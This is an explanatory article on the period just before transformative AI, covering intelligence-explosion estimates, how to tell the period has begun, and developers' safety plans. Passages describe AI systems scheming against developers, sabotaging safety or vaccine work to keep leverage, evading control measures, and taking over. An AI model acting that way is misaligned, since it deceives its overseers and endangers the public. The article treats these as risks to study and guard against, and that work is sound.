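# Preparing in advance for AI crunch time, the period just before transformative AI

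## What is AI crunch time, and why prepare for it in advance?

AI crunch time is a name for the months or few years just before and during the arrival of transformative AI, when AI systems speed up AI research and people have to make the biggest safety decisions in a hurry. The name comes from a fairly small circle of researchers, funders and forum writers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. They disagree about how long the period would last and how near it is, and some doubt that it will have a clear beginning. They discuss it early because some things people would want during crunch time may take longer to prepare than crunch time lasts.

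Transformative AI means AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can check that until long afterwards, so writers on the subject usually ask instead whether AI can do nearly all the work people now do at a computer. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting and strategy since 2018, uses a stricter test that she credits to the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The AI must beat the best human expert at every task that someone can do remotely, including software engineering and the desk-bound part of virology. In late 2025, she told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that she expected such AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

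AI might be able to do AI research well before it can do everything. Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work that produces the next AI systems (writing the training code, designing and running the experiments, deciding what to try next). This work is unusual because it produces better workers for the same job. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that AI itself causes.

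Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, roughly estimated how quickly AI could increase the world's total research effort in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold, which together imply a 25-fold increase in the effective number of AI researchers every year. This growth is hard to notice while AI contributes almost nothing. But if AI effort matched human effort and the trends held, total research effort would be about 13 times larger a year later, since AI effort would grow 25-fold while human effort barely changed. The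 calculation covers only thinking, and research needs other things too. Forethought expected much smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, called the whole present era "crunch time" and compared it to the hour before humanity's final exam. In a 2021 forum post, Eli Tyre borrowed the phrase and narrowed it to "final crunch time", the last few months to few years before transformative AI.

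Tyre kept hearing that nobody can tell this far ahead which work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) will prove useful, and that most of it will get done in the last years, when researchers can experiment on the systems that matter. People who said this usually concluded that present work has little value except as groundwork. Tyre accepted the premise for the sake of argument and asked what follows for someone who wants to help now. His answer was to equip whoever will be working in the last stretch. Those people would need positions close enough to the leading systems that their findings get built in. They should already have studied the relevant fields and practised the hands-on research that only powerful systems make possible. They would have to pick up radically new AI tools, perhaps one a month, and stay rested and steady, which he took as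 seriously as the rest. He described these ideas as brainstorming. He came to regret the label "final crunch time" because readers dropped the "final" and lost the distinction he had drawn, and he considered switching to "endgame", a word other writers use for roughly the same period.

People still dispute whether most relevant safety work will happen at crunch time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes this as a common saying and records the suspicion that people who say it have merely run out of ideas, but concedes that the reasoning has some logic, since AI may come to dominate alignment research. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* replies more directly that researchers in the last stretch will know more about how the dangerous systems work, and may have test results from early versions. It adds that they will also be under severe time pressure,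 since somebody else may deploy first if they hold back. It isn't obvious whether the added knowledge outweighs the lost time, and the answer probably depends on the kind of work. Waiting helps experiments that need the actual model but hurts work that needs a year of calendar time.

For a few years, preparing for crunch time meant planning for an unspecified date. In January 2025, *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) told people working on AI safety that there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time". Forecasts had shortened, a new type of model had appeared that gains ability by thinking for longer, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched it cheaply, spending on data centres had jumped, and developers seemed likelier to use their best models in-house before selling them. The post advised heavily discounting any plan that needs several years to produce results. Its claim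 gives no date, so events can hardly refute it, but the post does show people starting to treat crunch time as a reason to change jobs rather than a thought experiment.

The fullest account of the period is Cotra's interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026 as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan…*. At the time of recording, Cotra was a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, where she had led the grants for technical AI safety. She has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

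### The plan to have AI do the safety work

The interview's title ends with the plan, "use AI to make AI safe". Cotra interprets what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published to mean that all three expect to hand more and more of their safety work to AI as it improves, though some are more explicit than others about a distinct crunch time.

Under the plan, a developer that notices AI has automated most of its AI research moves much of that AI labour from building the next, stronger model to protective work, above all working out how to align that model. The developer doesn't assume that the AI doing this work is trustworthy, so its staff use control techniques (safeguards meant to hold even if the AI tries to get round them) and interpretability (methods for reading what is happening inside a model) until they feel able to rely on the results. Once they trust the new model enough,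 it helps with the one after that, and so on. Cotra would also use the AI labour for other defences, such as finding and patching security holes before attackers find them, speeding up the response to new pathogens, and helping governments find compromises.

To many people who worry about AI, this sounds like relying on the source of the problem to fix it. Cotra replies that societies have often used new technologies to manage the problems those technologies caused. Criminals used cars for drive-by shootings, but police also used them for patrols, and computers made hacking possible but can also monitor for it automatically. She thinks the principle is sound but the timing is a problem, because police had more than twelve months to adopt cars, and society may not have that long to adapt to AI.

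The plan works only if there is a period, which Cotra puts at six months to a year at least, when AI is good enough to change safety research but not yet too powerful to control. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days, there would be no such period to plan for. AI's abilities also have to develop in a helpful order. A system could be brilliant at making the next model learn more efficiently but useless at everything else, and developers would then run out of time without getting the help they needed. Cotra considers alignment research fairly safe from this problem because it resembles the machine-learning work that AI already does well. She is more worried about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design.

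Trust is a harder problem. If people check everything the AI produces, they become the bottleneck, but if they stop checking, they may give a hostile system the means to take over. Wiblin suggested in the interview that this problem is most serious when the task is alignment, and that an AI could more safely help with, say, defence against pandemics. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon later would have just as much reason to do a bad job on the vaccines.

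Asked how the plan is most likely to fail, though, she said the developers will probably just not carry it out, rather than naming sabotage. She expects their rivals to be close behind at the decisive moment, when any AI labour they use for safety can't be used to stay ahead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put 100 of them on safety, which is possibly more than it had before but still little compared with the pace of everything else. Wiblin noted in his summary of the conversation that none of the companies had made a quantitative commitment about the share of AI labour it would redirect. The case for the plan had not grown much firmer by the middle of 2026. Introducing a later episode of the same podcast, Reed (2026) reported the view of its guest, who runs research at a new nonprofit called Resolution. The guest thinks that the leading companies have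 broadly similar plans and that the combination could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. These are the judgements of well-placed people, and no experiment yet supports or contradicts them.

### The lead-time test

Wiblin raised one more way the plan could fail, the one that preparation can most directly address. The window might be short, projects take a long time to get going, and a company that hasn't thought ahead could spend the window debating whether to start. Cotra agreed that any plan is harder to carry out if it needs a large corporation to change course abruptly. She said she would rather see developers increase the share of computing power they devote to safety each year, so that the final increase is small.

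The worry fits in one line. A measure helps only if

detection delay + decision time + lead time < window

The window is the time between the start of crunch time and the point at which people can no longer correct mistakes with AI. Detection delay is the time from the start of crunch time until the people who must act know it has begun. Decision time is how long they then take to decide on a measure, and lead time is how long after that decision the measure first has an effect.

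Suppose, using invented numbers, that the window is 12 months. It takes 3 months to recognise what is happening, 2 months to agree on a response, and 9 months to put it in place, so the response arrives after 14 months, two months too late. Now suppose people had agreed beforehand on what would trigger the response and had done the slow groundwork, so that the decision takes half a month and putting the response in place takes 4 months. Recognition still takes 3 months, so the response is in place after 7.5 months, which leaves 4.5 months to use it.

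By the same numbers, preparation determines whether a measure works in time if the window is between 7.5 and 14 months. With a longer window, the unprepared response also works, only later. With a six-month window, even the prepared response fails, and the only measures that help are those already running when crunch time begins. This calculation is simplified, because a team can start building while the committee is still arguing, and a measure's first effect may be far short of its full effect. The window can also change. Cotra would like the world, on a clear warning, to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. That would give almost every measure time to work, but arranging the slowdown would also take time.

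A thought experiment in Forethought's paper suggests that decision time, one of the three terms on the left, is harder to shorten than it may look, even though people can in principle decide overnight. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to settle on an answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the Americans to take a quite different and far riskier course. Faster technology doesn't make people think faster, and parliaments and boards still meet on their usual schedules. But people can make some of the decisions in advance, while they have time to deliberate.

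### Work that AI cannot hurry

Work that AI will do quickly and well during crunch time is a poor use of scarce effort today, so Cotra's rule is to ask what the AI systems of that time will be worst at, compared with people working now. She expects them to be strongest at tasks where success shows up quickly, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't. Training a system to manage thousands of people through a one-year plan is much harder than training it to write a persuasive white paper. An AI might design an excellent protective mask but be no help in manufacturing ten billion of them.

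Her main candidate for early work is therefore physical infrastructure, meaning stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, and the capacity to detect new pathogens and scale up treatments. Factories take time to build even with good plans, and the AI abilities that make an engineered pandemic easier could come before the ones that help with construction. A colleague of hers at the funder was already working on this infrastructure.

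Social consensus is slow for different reasons. Cotra thinks some ideas need to circulate for years before officials will turn to them in an emergency, or even think to ask an AI to work out the details. One example is a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI progress and devote much of the available computing power to protective work. AI might well find terms that suit both sides, but people from the two governments would still have to meet, talk and ratify something they feel good about.

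Her remaining item is the use of AI inside government. Small rules and procurement obstacles make adoption slower there than in industry, and she fears that regulators will be far slower than the companies they oversee. Forethought also recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles, and it adds a category missing from Cotra's list, measures that are feasible only in advance, such as agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives. A company or country that doesn't yet know whether it will be ahead has a reason to sign such an agreement, but it loses that reason once it has won.

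All this is in tension with LintzA's advice to discount plans that take years, because the two recommendations depend on different dates for crunch time. If it was starting in early 2025, a five-year stockpiling programme was mostly wasted effort against this particular risk, but if it starts in the early 2030s, people should have begun such a programme by now. Someone unsure of the date has reason to pursue both quick and slow projects, and to prefer slow ones that are useful before they are finished, such as a mask stockpile.

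Most of this falls to four groups. Developers would have to redirect their AI systems, outside researchers would supply and check the methods, funders would pay for work that has no customer yet, and only governments can make laws and treaties.

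## How long would crunch time last, and how would anyone know it had begun?

The lead-time test is only as reliable as the estimate of how long crunch time will last. Estimates range from days to about a decade, partly because people disagree about how AI research works and partly because they measure between different starting and ending events.

### Where the clock starts and stops

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra dated the start of crunch time to when AI has automated all or almost all AI research at the leading developer, and progress there has become much faster than it was when people did most of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, choose nearly the same moment, when AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. This is a sensible starting point because from then on AI can improve itself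 without waiting for people, but it comes late, and outsiders can't easily see it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that AI might be able to do the research as well and as cheaply as people while a company goes on employing people, because of regulation or slow adoption. A test of what AI can do would then give an earlier date than a test of what work the company has handed over to it.

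Another option is to say crunch time has begun when research reaches a chosen speed, such as twice the usual pace of progress. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers objected that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI research might speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it. A speed threshold would detect that change. But a developer also speeds up when it buys more chips or hires more people, so somebody has to work out how much of the change AI caused.

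For practical purposes, crunch time could also start when someone with enough authority announces it and others believe them, because rival companies and governments act on what they think is happening. This is the only one of the three start points that people can choose to bring forward or delay, and it can come years before or after the real event.

The window closes when people can no longer correct mistakes with AI, and writers disagree about which event that would be. For Cotra, it is the arrival of an AI so capable that it could easily take over the world. Someone who thinks no AI could do that while people still run the factories would choose a later event. Cotra guesses that once AI beats the best human experts at all remote work, it could take one or two years for AI to direct enough machinery to run the factories that make its chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by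 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or produces more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new buildings, and the shortest estimates of the window cover only that loop.

### How shorter doublings add up

Software here means everything about an AI system except the chips, including the training method, the data, the network design and the tools around the model. Researchers often measure its progress by how long developers take to halve the computing power needed for the same result, which doubles the software's efficiency. Eth and Davidson collected several such measurements. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, although the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14. The cost of running a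 model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but some of that came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models.

Now suppose AI takes over the research and each doubling of efficiency takes a fraction f of the time the last one took. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes fT, the one after that f²T, and so on. The time for n doublings is

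T + fT + f²T + … + fⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

When f is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and the total is simply nT.

Ten doublings (n = 10) would make software about 1,000 times as efficient, which would take five years at the recent rate of one doubling every six months. If automation cuts the first doubling to three months (T = 3) and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before, all ten take 30 months with f = 1, about 20 months with f = 0.9, and about 13 with f = 0.8. If each doubling is slightly harder than the last (f = 1.1), they take about 48 months, and the last two each take longer than the six months that people needed without automation.

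When f stays below 1, the total time never passes T/(1 − f), however many doublings there are. With f = 0.8 and T = 3 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, so f must eventually rise. The number of doublings before it rises is what matters for preparation.

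The same arithmetic shows how much the choice of start point matters. As an invented example, suppose f = 0.8, the first doubling takes the usual six months, and people lose the ability to correct mistakes after 14 doublings.

| The clock starts when | Months since AI began to speed up research | Months left in the window |
|---|---|---|
| AI begins to speed up research | 0 | 29 |
| Research runs at about twice the old pace | 15 | 14 |
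| Research runs at nearly five times the old pace | 24 | 5 |
| An official body announces it, three months after the near-fivefold pace | 27 | 2 |

All four rows describe the same history. Most of the calendar time passes during the early, slow doublings, when the signs are weakest. By the time research runs at nearly five times the old pace, more than four-fifths of the time has passed, but half of the doublings are still to come.

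### What sets the speed of each doubling

Each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find, but it also gives the developer more AI researchers to look for it. The value of f depends on which effect is larger.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the difficulty through the returns to research. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. With returns of r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before. Meanwhile, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and only the number of researchers matters, then

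f = 2^(1/r) / 2

With returns of exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last (f = 1). With returns of about 1.2, each takes 90% as long as the last (f = 0.9), and with returns of about 1.5, 80% as long (f = 0.8). With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes a third longer than the last and the acceleration dies out.

So a modest difference in the returns determines whether progress speeds up explosively or fizzles out, and the two most relevant estimates differ on whether returns exceed the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson found that AI software efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of human researchers in the field, which implies returns above 1. Cunningham and colleagues found that staff numbers and experimental computing power at the leading companies were both growing roughly threefold a year. They took software efficiency to be growing threefold a year too, so their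 working estimate of the returns is 1. In other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping progress steady has required ever more research effort. Ho and Whitfill attribute the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, because the existing studies rely on flawed data and models.

The most obvious reason to doubt the simple formula is that AI researchers usually have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs for its products, and the rest on experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, and the number of experiments stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. With returns of 1.5, f rises from 0.8 to about 1.12, and the ten doublings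 take 53 months instead of 13.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Training a new generation of AI can take months, which seems to limit how fast each step can go, but they argue that better software helps here too. A run that took three months would take about six weeks after one doubling of training efficiency, if the developer were content with the same result. A developer that wanted a better model would have to use some of that gain on a larger run. Eth and Davidson consider these workarounds plausible, but nobody has shown that they keep up with a fast loop.

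Progress might also be uneven. Suppose a training process has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, and further savings then depend mostly on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will help more with some parts of the work than others. Some parts also have a ceiling. If low-level code already uses half of a chip's potential, research can at most double its speed. Spurts are most likely in tasks whose results are quick to check, such as making a model run faster. A better network design takes longer to check.

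Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent advances in training methods pay off mainly at large scale. If that is inherent to the algorithms, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful advances to make. But developers may have found large-scale methods simply because they were scaling up and looking for them. In that case, the evidence would be a poor guide to a period when chips are scarce and research is plentiful.

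### The estimates and their assumptions

Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. They conclude that it plausibly could, and that the first AI able to automate its own development might then produce dramatically better AI within months. They also assume that companies keep pursuing their short-term interests and that nobody coordinates a slowdown.

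In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that software improvements alone would probably pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but would be somewhat unlikely to pack in more than ten years. The estimate depends heavily on how far software can improve before it hits a limit. They based that limit on interviews in which they asked people to guess how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. When a critic objected online, one author agreed that the real uncertainty about the limit is much wider than their simulations allowed, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

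*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts about nine months between AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in March 2027, and superintelligence, in December. In the story, the leading company is so far ahead that it can keep its best models in-house and sell products only slightly better than its rivals', so outsiders would see little of this progress.

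Cotra's default is 12 months from the start of the explosion to a superintelligence that nobody can control, though she also mentions six and 18 months as possibilities. She thinks 12 months is too short to get everything in order, so she wants to stretch the transition. Twelve months would still meet the minimum of six months to a year for her plan to redirect AI labour, provided that people noticed the period approaching and the AI was useful for more than AI research. But the AI might spend months being useful only for improving training methods, then find one that suddenly produces general ability. Cotra thinks crunch time could partly remedy missing skills, because the AI would by definition be very good at AI research, and a developer could use it to build AI that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy.

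These short estimates aren't independent. Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra at the time of the interview, had published Davidson's earlier report on how fast AI progress might accelerate, and Cotra recommended his more recent work in the interview. All the estimates assume that f stays well below 1 for many doublings in a row, which nobody has yet observed.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a longer period, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Its forecast doesn't require a runaway software loop. It allows for a slowdown in training, because the largest training runs can grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs. The dangers it covers (new weapons, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space) would arrive one after another. A measure could come too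 late for the first but in time for the third, so someone preparing for all of them would have a different amount of time for each.

The window might also be too short to use, or never open. Cotra says that in the sudden jump that would defeat her plan, people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late. At the other extreme, the trend could stall because of limits on energy or chips, which is one of three possible futures Anthropic has described. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. In another of the three futures, AI keeps making companies more productive, and 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, but people still choose the direction. That world would be chaotic, and it might have no moment at which mistakes become impossible to correct.

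Cunningham and colleagues add reasons to expect slower progress. AI may accelerate only in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving more slowly in messier work. The economy may not grow fast enough to fund the research. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. None of these arguments rules out a short window, and the political one is weaker for a loop that runs on chips a company already owns.

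### Has it begun?

Public benchmarks can't settle whether crunch time has begun. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) cites this result but concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. It says that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

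In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how fast research is going overall. If the index measures a share of working time, and the part Claude leads now takes no time, people would still have the other 74% to do, so research would run about 1.35 times as fast. By this crude estimate, AI would have to lead half the work before the pace doubled. The real speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or lower, because someone has to check what it produces. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but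 human code review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic has also said that it has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is consistent with these figures.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. OpenAI chose both the milestone and the way of measuring it. Even if the claim is correct, a system that needs direction falls well short of near-full automation, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

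Surveys of staff give larger numbers. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic employees using Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive. METR is wary of such answers because its research has shown that well-calibrated ones are hard to get. In a controlled trial in 2025, it found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The models are much better now, so that result is probably weak evidence about 2026, but the trial is still a reason to prefer measurement to impressions.

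Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Historically, multiplying training efficiency by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points. If returns to research are 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by 2.7, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. If AI gave researchers no help then and quadruples their output now, as the Anthropic staff said, each point added only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself over that period.

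Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough, and it is sensitive to its inputs. Of the several estimates of software progress they list, they use threefold a year, but another, which covers the whole development process, is tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, each point needs to add only about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. The 9% is also an average. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

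As of autumn 2026, crunch time has not begun by Cotra's definition, because people still direct most of the research at both companies. Nor has it begun by a definition that requires a sustained doubling of pace, if Anthropic's account is right and its rivals are in a similar position. By the loosest definition, under which crunch time starts when AI noticeably speeds up AI research, it has almost certainly begun. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether we are already in crunch time arises because people use different definitions.

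Forecasts of when crunch time will start differ for similar reasons. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and practised forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. Someone could accept both forecasts, because if chips or data were the limit, an AI might have that ability without tripling the speed of growth.

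### Who could declare it, and what a mistake would cost

Developers will see the evidence first. Cotra's clearest signal is a company finding new insights faster than it used to, which she describes as a very late sign. An earlier one is the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, because having staff approve every change limits how fast a company can move. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. As a simple test of the chip limit, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help to estimate f before it matters.

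Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, whether their progress is surprisingly fast or embarrassingly slow. They also have less reason to act on what they know if they would be acting alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic holds that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Similarly, a developer that declared crunch time by itself would alert its competitors, and might speed up the race unless the declaration triggered obligations for them too.

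Cotra doubts that a government office of 10 or 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly enough, feel confident enough to raise the alarm, and get others to listen. She pictures a society-wide argument in which well-known sceptics look at the data and some change their minds. She names the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as someone whose change of mind would carry weight. She compares the argument to the one that followed President Biden's 2024 debate performance, when weeks of public discussion led up to his leaving the race. I expect AI to be a harder case, because millions of people watched the debate, whereas the start of crunch time may look like a change in one company's internal statistics. A public alarm therefore depends on how much developers disclose and to whom.

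People also use the same words to mean different things. Cotra was on a panel where the moderator asked whether AI that "can do everything humans can do" would probably exist by 2030. By her count, seven of the ten panellists thought so, yet eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much milder idea of such AI. If someone declared that crunch time had begun, people might likewise agree and mean only that the new models are impressive.

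After a false alarm, people may have dropped slow projects for quick ones, funders may have spent reserves they meant to save, and audiences are less receptive to the next warning. LintzA's January 2025 post was an alarm of a kind, and a two-year project abandoned on its advice would have had time to finish by the start of 2027. The advice may still have been right, since LintzA claimed only a good chance, but following it could have meant giving up a project that there was time to complete. If the short estimates are right, a missed alarm does more harm than a false one. In the invented history above, waiting for a near-fivefold speed-up rather than a twofold one uses up nine of the remaining 14 months.

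The trade-off has a simple form. Let p be the probability that crunch time has begun, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from missing a real one. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, the alarm is worth raising once the probability that crunch time has begun reaches about 5%. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. This ratio differs enormously between responses, so a single announcement is probably the wrong tool. Asking a developer for its internal productivity figures does little harm if the alarm is false, so it makes sense at a probability of a few per cent. Halting training at every leading company needs much firmer evidence, and by Cotra's account the firmest evidence arrives very late.

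## What do the published plans and checklists tell AI developers to do?

Several people inside or close to the AI companies have published lists of what a developer should do, and the lists have become more specific over time. In 2024 they were mostly research goals. By late 2026, OpenAI was naming the managers who are allowed to stop a training run.

### Bowman's nineteen goals

The most detailed early list is Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (September 2024). Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, but stressed that the list was his personal view and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points. He assumed that if AI able to replace any remote worker was possible, it would probably arrive before 2030, while business and politics still looked much as they did in 2024. He thought far more capable systems could follow within months or a few years.

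Bowman divided the work into three chapters according to what the company's best models can do. In the first, which is the present one, the models can't yet do nearly all remote work, and the company prepares. In the second they can, and the company has them do much of the remaining safety research. In the third they are far more capable than people. He gave the first chapter 19 goals, the second six and the third none. He expected the company to have made its most important decisions by the third chapter, and he hoped that institutions with more democratic legitimacy would make any that remained.

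Bowman's list starts with keeping up with the strongest competitors, because a safety team without access to the best models can't do much useful work. He put the company's safety commitments ahead of this goal, but the goal is still in tension with a later item, being ready to pause with no guarantee of when work could resume. Bowman admitted that a pause could threaten the company's survival, and he thought planning for one might determine whether the company could recover.

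The next steps are alignment good enough for the first AI research assistants, and safeguards that would work even if those assistants tried to cause harm. He accepted some remaining risk, since nobody would yet trust such systems with the biggest decisions and staff would probably catch bad behaviour in time.

Bowman thought that once models came close to human ability to work on their own, a company could no longer specify in advance exactly which tests they had to pass, and would have to make a safety case instead. The idea comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Bowman wanted the company to keep a few detailed draft cases at all times and to favour research that would fill a gap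 in one of them. This preparation takes little effort, and it lets staff find out which evidence is missing while they still have time to collect it.

He also wanted the tests for each level of danger to be ready one level early. In the first chapter, a company can set its tests to trigger well before a model becomes dangerous, then keep working for a while before testing again. Bowman expected that margin to disappear in the second chapter, when AI-driven improvements would arrive so quickly that testing would have to be almost constant and mostly automatic.

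All of this depends on the company's safety framework, and Bowman listed four ways to get it wrong. If it is too lax, the company takes unacceptable risks. If it is too strict, it forces an expensive pause that nobody can justify afterwards, which damages the company's credibility. If it is too vague, outsiders have no reason to trust it, and if it is too detailed too early, staff waste effort on the wrong things.

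He proposed judging a framework by the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses most fears about advanced AI. In the test, a rival company adopts the framework word for word and puts someone in charge who thinks such fears are nonsense. A good framework should still make that company behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see.

Bowman was fairly clear about who does what inside the company. Research teams build the safeguards, a separate stress-testing team challenges the claims made for them, and the board signs off. He doubted that outsiders would trust this arrangement by itself. He wrote that the most urgent problem Anthropic couldn't solve alone was the lack of respected outside organisations to judge safety cases. But he gave no dates, budgets or staff numbers, and he didn't say which of the 19 goals to drop if time ran short.

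### Hobbhahn's plan for a two- or three-year deadline

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, tried to set priorities in January 2025. He thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He imagined a company that agreed and would carry out his plan, but would accept at most three months' delay. He assumed that alignment methods would improve little, that nobody would stop racing, and that the American government would protect the leading project from spies and attackers but not slow it down.

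Under those conditions he asked, at minimum, that nobody steal the model and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research not be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. With both in place, he pictured that AI doing a century's worth of safety research in less than a year.

He sorted the work into layers. The first has six parts:

- keeping the model's written reasoning readable and honest
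- monitoring that reasoning, along with the model's actions and internal signals
- control methods that still work if the reasoning becomes unreadable
- a much better understanding of scheming
- better tests
- better security

The second layer, which he considered very important but less urgent, includes longer-range alignment research and company culture. He compared even the first layer to making sure a car has brakes before anyone thinks about seat belts.

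Hobbhahn thought that monitoring was unusually useful for the effort it takes and that nobody had tried very hard to make it work. The methods are simple but need a lot of tuning to catch real problems without constant false alarms, so he wanted every developer to have a full team working on it. On security, he doubted that a company could meet the strictest published standard within two or three years. Some of the measures needed when a company automates its research take years to develop, so they will be ready only if somebody starts on them before they feel urgent.

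Hobbhahn first said that leaving out any part of the first layer would very probably end in catastrophe. A commenter objected that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first research-grade AI from scheming successfully, even without the other control methods. Hobbhahn conceded the point about wording and said he meant that the risk would be higher than he was willing to accept. The difference matters to a company short of time because it needs to know how much risk each measure removes. Neither he nor the commenter had numbers for that.

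### OpenAI's rules for a training run

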